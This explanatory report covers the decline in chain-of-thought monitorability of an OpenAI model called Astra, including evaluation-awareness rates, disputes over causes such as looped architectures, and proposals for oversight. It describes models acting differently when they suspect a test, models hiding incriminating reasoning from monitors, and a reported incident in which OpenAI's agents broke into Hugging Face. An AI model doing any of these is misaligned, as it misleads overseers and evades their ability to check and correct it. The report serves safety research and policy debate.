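All these measurements could mislead if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, also tested Astra and found that Astra's CoT expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5's did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider its low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment.

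Testers read what models write to find out whether they are aware of being tested. A model that wrote less could therefore appear less aware without any change in its behavior. A high rate of apparent awareness is a clear warning, but a future drop would be reassuring only if the chain of thought were still informative.

### The dispute over what changed in Astra

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its CoT. It is fairly confident that no significant reward pressure acted directly on the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the change. It found that controllability rose with no-CoT capability, and Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said this held across a few generations of models. With so few generations, many things that grew over the same period would show a similar correlation.

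Controllability also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that more reinforcement learning reduced it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offers three explanations for the wider decline in monitorability: better pretraining, models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and the mixing of reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and penalties on them could spill over into the CoT even if the reasoning is not directly rewarded, as with the coding agent's end-of-task summary.

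Press reports pointed to a different cause, recurrent depth. In early September, The Information cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development in reporting that the model uses this technique, also called a looped transformer. Such a network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token, like the network in the earlier example that ran its layers twice. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had just acknowledged needing more monitoring, and that such techniques could make it difficult or impossible.

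Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits how much looping could contribute, but it doesn't rule out an effect. OpenAI's statement in the system card is about controllability, while looping should mainly affect no-CoT capability. OpenAI's later study found that some architectural changes improve that capability. Korbak claimed more broadly that a jump in intelligence caused the drop in monitorability, not architecture or direct pressure on the CoT.

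*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that general capability is the whole explanation. It estimates that Astra's other abilities would predict a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. The losses also seem concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count as evidence against the model, and pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading CoTs. These suspicions are reasonable, but outsiders can't test them without access to training runs that vary one factor at a time. The commentary adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst if true, because developers could reverse a training mistake more easily than they could give up intelligence.

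Other companies' models make it harder to single out one cause. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has even stronger control over its CoT than current models, and that nobody noticed this at its release because the test didn't yet exist. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Claude models also used to have more control than OpenAI's, and suggests Anthropic's accidental grading as a possible reason.

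### What developers should do

Google and OpenAI both aim not to reward models based on their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains Google's policy using a training run in which the company did so by accident. OpenAI's reason is that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to omit incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Redwood Research supports better safeguards against such mistakes but warns against focusing on them too much, because spillover, or fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models whose reasoning was already uninformative, could easily do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading.

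Others want developers to measure each model's monitorability and publish the results. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was an author of that paper. Constantin adds that the EU's code of practice turns the request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the AI Office. Micah Carroll of OpenAI favors shared limits on monitorability so that companies don't race to abandon it.

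The Astra results show that a single published score would be easy to misread, because it depends on the reasoning setting, the length of the CoT and what the monitor can see. Outsiders also have to trust the company's account. Redwood Research found OpenAI's report on accidental grading reasonable, but said it wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected the evidence. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball considered the alarm over Astra's architecture mistaken, but he wants legislation to establish independent technical assessments so that people don't argue about such questions on social media with almost no facts.

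The strongest disagreement is over architecture. Before seeing the system card, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' CoTs, so hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. Buck Shlegeris worries that a company with a looped model can later increase the looping enormously. Alex Mallen argues that companies would also lose a lot by returning to models that think in ordinary language.

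A commenter named xuan thought these reactions were too strong, because looping a few times resembles adding layers and the model still needs a CoT for longer problems. Xuan would worry more if Astra made about 100 passes before each token, but considered this unlikely because such models are hard to train. Pachocki's later statement supports that view of Astra, though it doesn't address Shlegeris's concern about future models. Korbak wanted the leading companies to jointly commit never to train a frontier model whose reasoning people can't monitor. According to *Loss of oversight*, which summarizes a UK AISI report, experts disagree about whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for the report, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

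Developers could also rely less on the CoT. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, training models specifically for oversight could become central as models need written reasoning less, though most such methods are at an early stage. Anwar and colleagues' label-free reward for informative reasoning is one example. OpenAI says it could maintain monitorability through activations, confessions or a combination of methods. The first layer of its internal monitoring system already consists of activation probes, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

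OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's evaluations, and that the company has extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its CoT, so a less informative CoT weakens that evidence. This objection doesn't apply to tests that directly measure what the model did. OpenAI also promises not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't published that limit.
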